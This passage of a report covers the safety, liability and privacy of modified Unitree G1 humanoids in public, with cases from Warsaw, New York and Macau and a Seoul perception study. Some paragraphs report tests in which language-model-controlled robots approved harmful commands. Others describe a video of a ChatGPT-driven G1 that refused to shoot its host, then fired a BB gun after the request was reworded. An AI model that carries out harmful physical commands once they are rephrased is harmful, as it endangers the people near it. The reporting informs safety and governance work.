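An owner with the EDU version can replace much of the software that moves the robot. Researchers usually hang a humanoid from a frame while they test such code, and MIT's G1 EDU came with a gantry for this, but a hobbyist on a sidewalk has no frame. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) describes a test in which Unitree's larger humanoid thrashed about, knocked over the computer controlling it, and stopped only when staff cut the power. The entry attributes the malfunction to badly tuned balancing software.

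Legit warns that the robot can become unstable if it receives commands from a program and the remote control at the same time. This is a problem because an owner whose program malfunctions is likely to grab the remote control.

Some owners connect a language model so that the robot can chat with passers-by. This adds little physical risk if the model only chooses words, but a model that also chooses movements can start one at the wrong moment. Researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University tested models on everyday scenarios, such as helping an older person at home, and included harmful instructions in some of them. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Lindahl (2025) reports that the researchers called for independent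 safety certification, as in aviation or medicine.

*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests on robots controlled by language models. The robots refused plainly malicious commands, but testers could still prompt them to do hazardous things. Barez, who works on AI governance at Oxford, wants safety measures that don't depend on the model being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arm can't enter. The zones are feasible if the robot's sensors can detect people reliably. A simple brake is harder to fit to a humanoid because it falls when its motors lose power.

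Two owners who take G1s out in public, one in Poland and one in Miami, say they steer the robots remotely most of the time because a malfunction could hurt someone. Their accounts are a better guide to how the robots are used on streets than the test results, which come from robots controlled by a model.

### Batteries, limbs and weapons

The G1's battery stores about 421 watt-hours, or 1.5 million joules, several thousand times the energy of the robot's fall. Unitree's *G1 Battery and Charger* forbids batteries from other suppliers and warns of fire and explosion. The official pack stops charging when it is full and cuts its output if it detects a short circuit or if the voltage drops to 39 volts. A copy may lack these protections. Even with the official pack, the robot loses its balance when the output is cut, so the manual tells users to stop when the charge drops below 10 percent. It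 also requires them to return a battery to the company for inspection after a serious blow, which is a demanding rule because the robot can fall.

Fitting a different arm changes the mass that the robot's balance software has to manage. Unitree limits each arm's load to about 2 kilograms on the standard G1 and 3 on the EDU, and notes that the limit varies greatly with how far the arm reaches. Humanoid Guide gives 3 to 5 kilograms, but Unitree's lower figure is safer to use.

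Owners rarely fit weapons to their robots. OECD's *Weaponized Robot Dogs Raise AI Safety Concerns Amid Demonstrations and Security Flaws* (2022) records a YouTuber's demonstration of a robot dog carrying a gun. In December 2025 the YouTube channel InsideAI showed what appeared to be a G1, speaking through ChatGPT, refusing to shoot its host and then firing a BB gun at him after he reworded the request. PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* said a person had helped send the commands without changing the model's instructions. Robohorizon's *AI 'Jailbreak' Hype Masks Real Robot Threat* (2025) called the scene staged and said a human was piloting the robot. The video is therefore poor evidence of what a language model would do alone, but it shows that arming a small humanoid takes little effort.

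Terms of sale that ban weapons don't physically stop an owner from arming a robot. Companies that run a model on their own servers have more power, because they can cut off access. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* that OpenAI did this to an engineer who had linked ChatGPT to a motorized rifle. If an owner runs a model on a home computer, no company can cut off access in this way.

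### Changes the owner doesn't know about

Outsiders may also be able to modify a robot. In April 2025, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reported that two researchers had found an apparent backdoor in the Go1, a Unitree robot dog, that allowed anyone to spy on customers. In a statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree called it a vulnerability and blamed hackers.

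In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let someone nearby take complete control of several Unitree models, including the G1. A compromised robot could infect others around it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Makris and Finisterre had told Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. According to Humanoid Guide's summary a year later, independent researchers had still not documented a public firmware patch.

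Unitree handled the next report better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Olivier Laflamme found further flaws in the G1, and that Unitree fixed the cloud service part of the problem within about two months and paid $5,000 in rewards. But The Hacker News could not confirm, in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), that any firmware release had fixed the robot itself. Laflamme warned that an intruder could disable collision detection and other safety checks.

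None of these reports describes an attack that hurt someone. The security company Alias Robotics has also alleged that the G1 sends audio, video and location data to China without notifying its operators. Unitree says it collects no private data without authorization, and no independent audit has settled the dispute. Hacking was among the reasons for the American restrictions on new foreign robots, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

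### When a change makes someone a manufacturer

From January 20, 2027, the European Union's machinery regulation will define a "substantial modification". A change counts if it meets four conditions:

- Someone makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine has gone on the market or into use.
- The maker did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
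- It calls for new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The last condition excludes many dangerous changes. A modification is not substantial if the owner can deal with the danger by undoing the change or keeping people away.

A business that substantially modifies a G1 takes on the duties of its manufacturer. It must assess the risks, keep technical documentation for 10 years, declare on its sole responsibility that the robot complies, and attach the CE mark and its own contact details. If the robot proves dangerous, the business must correct or recall it. FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a Dutch industry guide, warns of substantial fines for breaking the regulation and, in exceptional cases, jail. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who become the manufacturer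 after any change that might affect compliance.

The regulation exempts non-professionals who modify their own machines for their own use. A hobbyist may fit a heavier arm without carrying out an assessment. The owner in Miami would probably not qualify for this exemption in Europe, because he charges for his robot's appearances at parties and corporate events.

The European Union's product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), adopts the threshold for a substantial modification in the relevant safety rules. Where those rules set none, it applies a broader test, under which a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. This test could matter in the few weeks when the new liability rules apply but the machinery regulation doesn't yet. Adding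 a fighting routine could count as substantial under it even if no extra guard would help.

Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control is liable as its manufacturer only if they then supply it or put it into service in the course of a commercial activity. A show company that modifies its G1 could argue that the robot was already in service and so can't be put into service again. A court should reject this argument, because it would let a business rebuild a robot and use it among crowds without being liable as its manufacturer.

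A bystander hurt by a hobbyist's modified robot may have no product liability claim against anyone, because the hobbyist is not a manufacturer and Unitree can say that the defect arose after the sale. In most countries the victim would have to prove that the hobbyist was careless.

### What the original maker still owes

The maker remains liable for defects that the modification didn't cause. It can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the robot went on the market, but this defense fails if the defect comes from software, missing safety updates or substantial modifications within the maker's control. A third party's change counts as within the maker's control if the maker authorizes or consents to it.

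The directive's preamble suggests that Unitree doesn't consent to whatever code buyers write just by selling them a developer kit, because making it technically possible to add a component isn't enough. Unitree would, however, be consenting to a routine that it reviewed and distributed through its own app.

The directive also treats the ability to supply updates as control, and the G1 receives updates over the air. If Unitree knew of a security flaw and did not fix it, and an intruder used the flaw to steer a robot into someone, Unitree would be liable for the defective robot.

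Unitree disclaims responsibility for damage from unauthorized modification in the terms for its robot dogs, and Legit's sheet has a similar clause for humanoids. Under the directive, such a clause can't limit the maker's liability to an injured person.

### The American rule on altered products

Many American states hold a seller strictly liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change" from the condition in which it was sold. Arizona gives the maker a defense if an alteration after sale caused the accident and the maker could not reasonably have foreseen the alteration. Other states differ on whether the maker is still liable when the alteration was foreseeable.

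New York law is more favorable to makers. In 1980 the state's highest court ruled for the maker of a molding machine after the buyer had cut a hole in the safety gate and a worker was hurt. In 1998, in the case of a 17-year-old who lost his hand in a meat grinder, the same court held that a maker may still have to warn about the danger of removing a guard. A maker that knows its customers remove a safety feature may therefore be liable if it doesn't warn them.

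American law differs from European law mainly in how it treats the person who modifies the robot. American courts may treat a company that rebuilds and resells machines as a manufacturer, but someone who alters a robot and keeps it is normally liable for negligence. The lawyer on Mondaq expects the first serious home-robot lawsuits to resemble the early cases over Tesla's Autopilot, with manufacturers arguing that the user misused the product or failed to supervise it.

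### A hat, a fighting routine and a heavier arm

Suppose an owner puts a wide-brimmed hat on a G1, the brim covers the laser sensor, and the robot walks into a toddler. The owner was probably careless, but the hat is not a substantial modification under European law because taking it off removes the added risk.

Unitree could also be liable. TIN Media's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Warmly Welcomed and Captivates Audiences Worldwide* carried a press release praising the Rizzbot's cowboy hat and silver chain, so the company would struggle to argue, in Europe or in Arizona, that a hat was unforeseeable. The victim could argue that the robot should detect a blocked sensor and refuse to walk, as many cars warn their drivers about a blocked camera. That argument would be weaker if a person was steering and the robot wasn't using the sensor to avoid people.

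A show company might download a free spinning-kick routine for its G1 EDU and perform it in a mall. If performing it safely requires a system that detects people and blocks the kick, and installing that system means changing the robot's safety controls, the routine meets the last condition. The company then takes on the manufacturer's duty to assess the robot, and it is liable even without fault if the kick hurts a child.

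The show company could reply that Unitree sells the EDU for custom movements and so foresaw the change. If a court agreed, the modification would not be substantial. But Unitree's risk assessment should then have covered hard kicks near people, and the child would have a stronger claim against Unitree. Whoever wrote the routine could rely on the exemption for non-commercial open-source software, which is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research, according to the draft preamble on EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The show company can't rely on that exemption for its own use of the routine.

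In the United States, the child would sue the show company for negligence, and Unitree would point to the added routine in its defense. That defense would be weaker if Unitree had advertised the robot's martial arts.

**The heavier arm.** A small workshop fits a gripper that adds 3 kilograms, held 0.4 meters in front of the body. The center of mass of the 35-kilogram robot moves forward by

3 × 0.4 / (35 + 3) ≈ 0.032 meters.

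Suppose the toes reach 10 centimeters past the ankles. The robot can recover from a forward push without stepping only if the resulting speed, multiplied by the 0.27 seconds worked out earlier, is less than the distance left to the toes. The highest speed it can recover from this way is 0.10 / 0.27 = 0.37 meters per second with the original arm and 0.068 / 0.27 = 0.25 meters per second with the gripper, about a third less. Balance software trained on varying loads would still keep the robot up in most conditions, but more pushes would force it to step, and some would make it fall.

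This change fits the European definition best, because it increases the risk of a fall and requires new measures to keep the robot stable. If the workshop sells the robot and it topples onto someone, the workshop is liable as its manufacturer. If the battery catches fire instead, the workshop can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification didn't affect, and the victim can claim against Unitree. An American court would probably also find Unitree not liable for the fall, unless the company knew that buyers were fitting such arms.

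### Who should hold the keys

Locking a robot's software protects bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk of untested changes. Few hobbyists can test a change to balance software on enough surfaces and against enough pushes. But Unitree locks the standard G1 while selling an unlocked developer version at several times the price. Buyers of that version can run untested code on the same street, so the lock excludes people with less money as well as those with less skill.

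Owners have good reasons to open their robots. The standard G1 has an eight-month warranty, and opening the shell without permission ends it. An owner who can't replace a worn joint may keep walking the robot with it. The EU's repair directive requires makers of certain goods to repair them after the warranty ends, and it covers products with e-bike batteries but not humanoids. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted to make connected products more secure, a repair isn't a substantial modification if it leaves the product's intended purpose and its compliance with the security rules unchanged.

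Security research also depends on access. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". American copyright law generally prohibits breaking software locks, but regulators renew exemptions every three years. The current exemptions cover good-faith security research and the repair of consumer devices.

*Boundaries & Disclaimer for Secondary Development*, from another Chinese maker, AgiBot, lets owners write programs for the X2 robot but prohibits running them on the computer that controls its motion or altering its power system. This division is sensible because owners could change speech, gestures and errands while limits on speed and force near people stay in a small locked part that outside researchers may inspect. University laboratories that need to change the balance software could unlock that part if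 they keep the robot on a frame or behind a fence.

### What happened with unlocked e-bikes

Some owners already remove a safety limit from the e-bikes they ride on city streets. In the EU and Britain, the motor of an ordinary e-bike must stop assisting at about 25 kilometers per hour, but owners bypass this with software or a small plug-in device. At 45 kilometers per hour, the bike and rider have more than three times as much kinetic energy as at 25.

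Governments have responded to modified e-bikes with roadside checks and heavier penalties. Dutch police measure the speed of suspect bikes on portable rollers, British police can seize illegal ones as uninsured motor vehicles, and France made removing the limiter a crime in 2019, with up to a year in prison. These measures take individual bikes off the road, but there is little evidence that they have made removing the limiter rare. Seizure totals mostly reflect how hard the police looked, and some riders can restore the limit from a phone before an officer reaches them. Some motor makers have built in detection that cuts the power when it finds tampering, which covers every new bike with these motors without a police check.

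Rules for sellers have a somewhat better record on battery fires. In September 2023 New York City banned the sale of e-bikes and batteries without safety certification. The fire department counted 268 lithium-ion battery fires that year and 277 in 2024, while deaths fell from 18 to 6. Warnings against charging near exits probably account for part of the drop in deaths. People also kept using uncertified batteries they already owned.

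Roadside checks would work even less well for humanoids than for e-bikes. Police can identify an unlocked e-bike in a minute by running it on rollers, but they have no equivalent test for changes to a robot's balance software. The robot would have to signal the change itself, for instance with a light that only the locked part can control and that changes color when the safety software isn't the maker's. Regulators could require such a light from the few companies that make nearly all the humanoids on sale, but robots already in private hands would not have one.

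## Humanoids that film and startle passers-by: Warsaw, Macau and New York

Collision-avoidance software does not stop a humanoid from filming or frightening people. In 2026, humanoids in Warsaw, New York and Macau touched nobody but still drew complaints about one or both.

### Warsaw: a robot with a following

Edward Warchocki is a Unitree G1 that wears a diamond-studded Rolex. Radosław Grzelaczyk, co-founder of the company MERA Robotics, brought it from China, and the software developer Bartosz Idzik connected it to a language model so it could talk. Its first video, which showed it ordering food at a McDonald's, appeared on February 21, 2026, according to ThePrint. The robot's website, which promotes it commercially, claimed 1.5 billion views within 45 days. Euronews' *Humanoid robot chases wild boars in the Polish capital Warsaw* (2026) covered its best-known clip, filmed in a parking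 lot.

A person steers Edward, the Polish G1 mentioned earlier, most of the time. The project's purpose has shifted, and that change has legal consequences. Robots In Life's *Why No Country Has a Law for the Robot*, a post on an anonymous blog, quotes the project's creators as calling it non-commercial and "a kind of joke". Universe Magazine's *Not Boston Dynamics* describes advertising contracts and a company that built a business around the robot.

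Strangers posed for photos with the robot on the sidewalk. Its first few outings had gone less well because it couldn't speak yet and people were "clearly scared", according to a magazine profile on Fast Feed. On March 25 its owners took it to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, where it gave a speech and politicians took selfies with it. It later appeared on a political TV program and called for robots to have the same rights as humans, according to Ground News' *An Unusual Guest in the Studio*.

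Polish officials have mostly discussed robots in connection with jobs. *Robot revolt?* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that in September a Polish company marched robots outside the digital affairs ministry to demand AI rules that would protect workers. According to Notes from Poland, the minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, went out to meet protesters, apparently at the same event, and announced a committee on AI development and safety.

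### New York: a robot collecting data in a park

In late October 2026, CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* (2026) described a humanoid that stopped pedestrians in Manhattan, though the blurb for CBS's video put it in Brooklyn. Brooklyn is more likely, since two other outlets placed a humanoid in Brooklyn Bridge Park at about that time. IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026) identified it as an $89,000 robot from the American electric car company Faraday Future. A person controlled it remotely while developers collected data for future uses, which may include childcare. 星島日報's *AI機械人現身公園學習互動* (2026) reported that the crowd received it warmly, while CBS mentioned both curiosity and concern.

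The company did bring its robot to Manhattan on December 3. According to the AFP report *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* in Japan Today, the robot walked down a packed Fifth Avenue without bumping into anyone and drew dozens of spectators, many of whom filmed it. "It was staring me down," said one passer-by, who called it "freaky". Executive chairman Jerry Wang said the company had sold about a dozen of the full-size model.

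Advertisers had used humanoids in New York before. In the summer of 2025, the investment firm KraneShares promoted a fund by sending a remote-controlled Unitree robot down Fifth Avenue (NDTV's *Hot Dogs, Selfies, Sneakers*, 2025). Joseph Dube, the firm's head of marketing, said that people were amazed and "some people were terrified" (Nguyen, *Humanoid robot shocks New Yorkers as it walks in public*, 2025). A Brooklyn doctor used another humanoid to publicize his vein clinic (NYU Tandon's *Robots in our midst*).

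AFP quoted no city official on the December walk. In 2019 New York's transportation department ordered FedEx to take its delivery robots off the streets, citing a state ban on motor vehicles on sidewalks. The city doesn't appear to have publicly taken the same position on humanoids, although much the same argument would apply.

### What the robot picks up

Besides the depth camera and laser scanner in its head, the G1 carries four microphones. Robots In Life counts six camera feeds, but these need not come from six cameras, because a depth camera of this type produces a color picture, two infrared pictures and a distance map. It also writes that the robot captured "3D maps of every face" nearby, a task for which the laser scanner is poorly suited. The scanner measures 200,000 points per second, and a face two meters away fills less than a thousandth of the sphere around the scanner. If the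 points were spread evenly over that sphere, about 140 would land on the face each second. The actual field of view is narrower, so a few hundred might, each with an error of about a centimeter. That is enough to detect a person but too coarse to recognize one. The color camera can record a recognizable face, as any phone can.

The data's destination is harder to establish. The blog describes firmware that contacts servers in China every five minutes and that the owner can't switch off. It also quotes a Unitree privacy policy under which information "will be stored in the People's Republic of China". Unitree denies collecting private data without authorization.

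At 12 bytes per point, the laser scanner alone produces 2.4 megabytes a second, or 720 megabytes in five minutes, and an owner on a phone connection would probably notice uploads that large. Nobody would notice the upload of five minutes of compressed speech, which takes only about 0.6 megabytes. The small size of the regular messages therefore doesn't prove that they contain only battery levels and motor temperatures, though that may well be the case.

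The Warsaw robot's owners openly publish videos of its encounters, but they haven't named the provider of the language model that processes its conversations. A passer-by who talks to the robot may be sending her voice, or a transcript of it, to a company she has never heard of.

### Does no law apply?

Robots In Life argues that Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), fails on the street because nobody can say who is responsible for the data and a robot can't get consent from everyone it passes. According to the post's title, no country has a law for such a robot. That was a fair description of early 2026 if it means a law written specifically for humanoids that film streets, but the broader claim that no law applies is wrong.

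The GDPR has a narrow exemption for people who process data for purely personal or household purposes. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice refused it to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also covered the public path outside his house. The court had already held that the exemption does not cover publishing personal details online for anyone to see. Someone who films her children with an R1 and keeps the video at home is probably exempt. Warchocki's owners publish to millions of people, so they would not be exempt even without the advertising contracts.

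Responsibility falls on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. Several people can be controllers at once, so having several candidates doesn't mean that no one is responsible.

| Who | What they decide | Probable role |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's owners | where it goes, what they record and publish | joint controllers |
| A helper holding the controller | little, if following instructions | acts for the owners |
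| The language model's provider | how to process speech for the owners | processor, or controller if it reuses the speech for itself |
| Unitree | what the firmware sends to its servers | controller, if the data relates to identifiable people |

The court took this approach in 2019 with a shopping website that had embedded Facebook's "like" button. It held the site jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and passing it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did afterward. By the same reasoning, an owner who knows that a robot sends passers-by's data to its maker shares responsibility for that transfer.

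A controller can rely on a legitimate interest instead of consent if the recording is necessary for that interest and the rights of the people filmed don't outweigh it. Using a camera to avoid walking into someone easily meets this test, especially if the software discards the picture at once. Publishing a close-up of a frightened stranger for entertainment probably fails it, because the owners could blur her face or ask her permission.

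The controller also has to tell people about the recording. Regulators have applied the same law to fixed and moving cameras, though the blog objects that European guidance was written with fixed cameras and signposts in mind. Sweden's data protection authority fined Stockholm's public transport company in 2021 over its ticket inspectors' body cameras, and in December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in the same dispute that the company had to inform passengers at the moment of filming. A short notice can give the essentials and point to the rest, and a humanoid's chest has room for a camera symbol, the owner's name and a code to scan.

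The blog overstates some of the other duties. The GDPR requires a formal impact assessment for systematic monitoring of public areas on a large scale, and one robot on an afternoon walk may not reach that scale. An ordinary picture of a face counts as biometric data only when software processes it to identify the person. The AI Act's ban on live facial recognition in public concerns identification for law enforcement, although the blog suggests it could cover a robot's obstacle avoidance. A private owner who used a robot to recognize strangers would instead be subject to the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data.

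Warchocki's owners have a better defense than the claim that there is no controller. Poland exempts journalistic and artistic expression from much of the GDPR, including the duties to have a legal basis and to inform people, and a talking robot with a fictional biography might count as a performance. The exemption would be hard to apply to an advertisement, and it wouldn't cover data sent to Unitree. Polish copyright law also requires consent to publish a person's likeness, unless the person is famous or only a detail of a larger scene. A woman whom the robot follows and questions might have a claim under that rule, though a woman in the background of the video has none.

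People in Brooklyn had less protection. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and New Yorkers can usually film one another in public. State law bans the use of a person's picture in advertising without written consent. It also makes it a crime for someone who isn't present to listen in on a conversation through a device without the consent of at least one party, which could apply to a remote operator using a robot's microphones. Neither rule stops a company from using ordinary street footage to train its robots.

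### Why no regulator has stepped in

Robots In Life counted no GDPR enforcement action against anyone operating a humanoid, and no authority appears to have announced one since. Poland's data protection authority, UODO, has pursued small cases, and its bulletin lists a ruling in which the country's highest administrative court backed it over cameras in garbage shelters. A humanoid's operator may be harder to pursue. A housing cooperative with a camera above its bins has a fixed address and neighbors who can complain, but someone filmed by a robot for four seconds may never learn who owned it.

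A complaint about data sent to China would have a stronger precedent. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros in 2025, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data without adequate protection. TikTok had European offices that could answer questions and pay, but when an individual imports a robot from Hangzhou, the importer is the only party a regulator can easily reach.

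Security law will add some pressure on makers. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start in December 2027 and, as the blog points out, generally don't apply to robots sold before then. But since September 2026 makers have had to report security holes that attackers are exploiting, including in older products.

### Macau: a fright in a narrow lane

At about 9 p.m. on March 5, 2026, a woman in her seventies stopped in a narrow pedestrian lane in Macau's Patane district to look at her phone, and a humanoid robot advertising an education center came up behind her. IBTimes UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman* reported that the robot, a Unitree G1, couldn't get around her, so it waited with its lights on. Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian* reported that the lights alarmed her when she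 turned around.

A video shows her shouting at the robot while it waves its arms and a crowd watches. "You're making my heart race!" she said, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*, another AFP report. Police said the robot hadn't touched her and she had no injuries, but she felt ill and went to the hospital. The center's head, Mak Kin Choi, told a broadcaster that he went with her and took her home early the next morning. She did not pursue a complaint.

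Social media users joked that police had arrested the robot, and reports differ on what the officers did. *Macau* (2026), by Portugal's news agency Lusa, reported that they took it away to prevent further incidents, while the police told AFP that they "did not seize" it. Mok's *Robot ‘arrested’ after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau* describes officers escorting the robot from the scene and returning it to its operator nearby, which is consistent with both accounts. The officers reminded the operator, a man in his fifties who said he was running a test, to avoid causing danger or alarm.

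The robot would have satisfied a collision rule, because it detected a pedestrian, gave way and stopped. But stopping directly behind the person at night made the encounter frightening.

### When the law pays for a fright

Courts long distrusted claims of harm from fright, since anyone can say they were scared. In 1896 New York's highest court rejected the claim of a pregnant woman who miscarried after a streetcar's horses came so close that she stood between their heads, because the horses hadn't touched her. The court abandoned that rule in 1961, although a few states, such as Georgia, still generally require a physical impact. In New York today, a victim normally has to show that someone's carelessness endangered her or made her fear for her safety, and that real harm followed.

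English law allowed recovery earlier. In 1901 a court accepted a pregnant barmaid's claim because she had reasonably feared for her own safety when a horse-drawn van crashed into the pub where she was working.

The woman in Macau would have had a plausible but small claim. Macau's civil code follows Portugal's in presuming that a person who has charge of a thing and a duty to watch over it is at fault for any harm it causes, unless they prove otherwise. If a court applied that presumption to the robot, the center would have to show that its operator took proper care. It could point to the staff who were supervising, but she could answer that none of them spoke to her before the robot came close.

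The center might also argue that an ordinary person would have been startled for a moment and walked on. That argument has some force if the defendant could foresee only a brief scare. But if physical harm to an older pedestrian was foreseeable, her frailty would usually not reduce the defendant's liability, as in the Tempe case. If the woman in Macau had jumped backward and broken a hip, her claim would have been worth many times the cost of one night in the hospital.

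The European Union's new product liability directive counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as personal injury. A person with a diagnosed anxiety disorder could claim against a robot's manufacturer even if the robot never touched them, provided they proved that it was defective and that the defect caused the disorder. A fright that passed within hours would probably not qualify.

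### Warning, distance and an escort

The operator in Macau could have easily prevented the scare. A humanoid 1.3 meters tall can reach about that far if it falls, and a startled person may step back 0.7 meters, so two meters is a sensible minimum distance behind someone who hasn't noticed it. If the lane is too narrow to pass comfortably, the robot should wait two meters back while a person walks ahead and asks to pass.

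Sound can warn people who are facing away and can't see a robot's lights. The EU already requires quiet electric cars to make a noise at low speeds. If a humanoid walking at 1 meter per second chimes five meters behind someone, she has three seconds before it reaches the two-meter limit. Constant chiming in a crowd would be a nuisance, so the robot should chime only when someone close ahead has her back turned. A deaf pedestrian would still need the human escort.

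After the incident, two Macau legislators, Chao Ka Chon and Kou Ngon Seng, asked for registration, liability insurance, prior notice and on-site supervision. Registration and insurance would help a victim claim compensation. The center said supervision was already in place, so a rule would have to specify where the supervisor stands. An escort in a bright vest can speak to passers-by first and show who is in charge by walking beside the robot, on the side nearest the public, instead of following at a distance to stay out of the video.

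In Hong Kong, the legislator Wong Kam-fai cited people startled by robots when he asked whether developers should have to keep records of their algorithms' decisions, TVB News reported. The technology secretary, Sun Dong, promised to monitor developments. The records Wong asked about would help after a collision, but in Macau they would only have confirmed that the robot stopped. Not all of Macau's legislators were wary. In May, Chui Sai Peng proposed a humanoid police team to improve security and the city's image with tourists, according to Lusa.

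A robot's appearance can frighten people even when it stays in place. In November 2026, a hospital in Nanjing removed a guide robot with long black hair and a white medical gown after a visitor wrote online that it had nearly made her faint, according to the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. A photograph showed the robot with its head bowed.

Warchocki's owners had dealt with passers-by's fear on their first outings by giving the robot a voice. This reduces privacy, because a robot that holds conversations has to pick up strangers' speech and send it to a language model. In Macau, a recorded "excuse me, robot behind you" would have been enough, and it needs no microphone.

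## Does a street feel safe with a robot in it? An experiment and field studies

The fright in Macau was one woman's reaction to one robot in a narrow lane at night. To learn how pedestrians respond more generally, researchers have asked people how safe a street with a robot looks and filmed people walking past robots. People's answers don't always match their behavior, and nearly all the footage shows robots on wheels.

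### Pictures of three Seoul streets

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Robots in the City*, tested how a robot changes the perceived safety of a street. They started with pictures of three places in Seoul: a primary arterial road, a secondary one and a local street. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they removed the people and vehicles, set each scene both on a clear summer day and at midnight, and put back a typical number of people for the hour. They made three versions of each of the six scenes: without a robot, with a delivery robot and with a humanoid.

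Participants first read that the delivery robot brought parcels and food, while the humanoid patrolled the street for security and assisted pedestrians who needed help getting around. They then saw two versions of the same scene at a time and chose the one that looked safer, with no option for a tie. Each of the six scenes had three possible pairs, so each participant made 18 choices.

Only 25 of the participants were human. The other 500 were "personas", short descriptions of invented Koreans giving their gender, age, occupation, income and home region. A language model uses each description to generate the answers that person might give. Two fairly small models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-26B, each answered for all 500 personas, producing about 18,000 simulated choices, compared with 450 human ones. To compare them directly, the researchers matched each human with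 ten personas of the same gender and age group.

| Share of choices | 25 people | Qwen, matched | Gemma, matched | Qwen, all 500 | Gemma, all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot over no robot | 59% | 53% | 48% | 45% | 41% |
| Humanoid over no robot | 28% | 13% | 37% | 13% | 29% |
| Humanoid over delivery robot | 24% | 4% | 7% | 4% | 5% |

Across all 500 personas, both models rated the street without a robot safest, the street with the delivery robot second, and the street with the humanoid last. The people also put the humanoid last, but they chose the delivery robot over no robot slightly more than half the time.

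Both people and the models chose robots more often at night. People chose the delivery robot over no robot in 51 percent of comparisons by day and 68 percent at midnight, and the humanoid in 19 percent by day and 37 percent at midnight. Qwen's shares rose by similar amounts. Gemma's matched personas chose the humanoid in 8 percent of daytime comparisons and 65 percent of nighttime ones, an increase about three times as large as the human one.

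The models' choices differed most from people's when both pictures contained a robot. People chose the humanoid about one time in four, while the models almost never did. A company that tested its robot only on simulated pedestrians would therefore have found the right direction of the effect but greatly misjudged its size.

Some of the simulated answers were also unstable. When the researchers repeated a question with the left and right pictures swapped, Qwen chose the same picture only 52 percent of the time if the choice was between the delivery robot and no robot, about what chance would give. For choices between the two robots, the figure was 93 percent.

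Persona age mattered more than income or region. In both models, the delivery robot's share against no robot fell from about half in the youngest group to about a quarter among those over 70. No one could check this against human responses, because all the human respondents were in their 20s, 30s or 50s. This is a serious gap, since falls are most dangerous for older pedestrians.

### Why people chose as they did

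Fifteen of the 25 people explained what had mattered to them. A man in his 30s worried about malfunctions and had seen on YouTube that a humanoid "moves dangerously, like a seizure, when it falls". A man in his 20s thought a delivery robot was unlikely to injure anyone, but he would not want to meet a humanoid in the middle of the night.

A woman in her 30s said she couldn't predict where either robot would move. The humanoid made her especially uneasy because its purpose and role were unclear to her, even though she had just read a description of both robots. Requiring operators to publish a humanoid's purpose might therefore do little to reassure people who meet it on the street.

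Others found a robot reassuring. One man said that a robot gave him something to rely on at night, but that by day, when the street already felt safe, the robot itself was the threat. One woman felt safer on a dark street with the light from a delivery robot than on an empty one.

The models gave similar reasons. By day, 74 percent of the topics in Gemma's reasons for avoiding the delivery robot concerned collisions or a blocked path. Its reasons for avoiding the humanoid were mostly about threat or unfamiliarity, and its reasons for choosing the humanoid were almost all about protection. The protection result means little, because the instructions told the model that the humanoid was a security patrol.

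### What 25 people can support

Each person compared the same two kinds of street six times, so there are 150 answers for each pair, but one person's six answers are not independent. A cautious approach is to treat them as a single answer, which leaves a sample of 25. The 95 percent range for a share p is then roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/25).

This gives 10 to 46 percent for the humanoid against no robot, and 7 to 41 percent for the humanoid against the delivery robot. Both ranges are below 50 percent, so people like these respondents very probably find the humanoid less safe. The range for the delivery robot against no robot is 40 to 78 percent, so the small preference for it could be due to chance. The difference between day and night is plausible because it appeared among the people and in both models, but its size is uncertain. The study included 12 women and 13 men, too few to draw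 useful conclusions about gender.

This calculation accounts only for chance variation, not for whether 25 unpaid volunteers represent Seoul or three streets represent cities in general. The study also didn't vary the robots' stated jobs, so it can't separate the effect of a humanoid's body from the effect of describing it as a guard. People might judge humanoids that aren't guards more harshly, such as those that owners walk through Warsaw or Miami. Respondents also saw only still pictures, so the robots couldn't startle them, and they had to imagine the movements that several of them said they feared.

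### What pedestrians do for a robot

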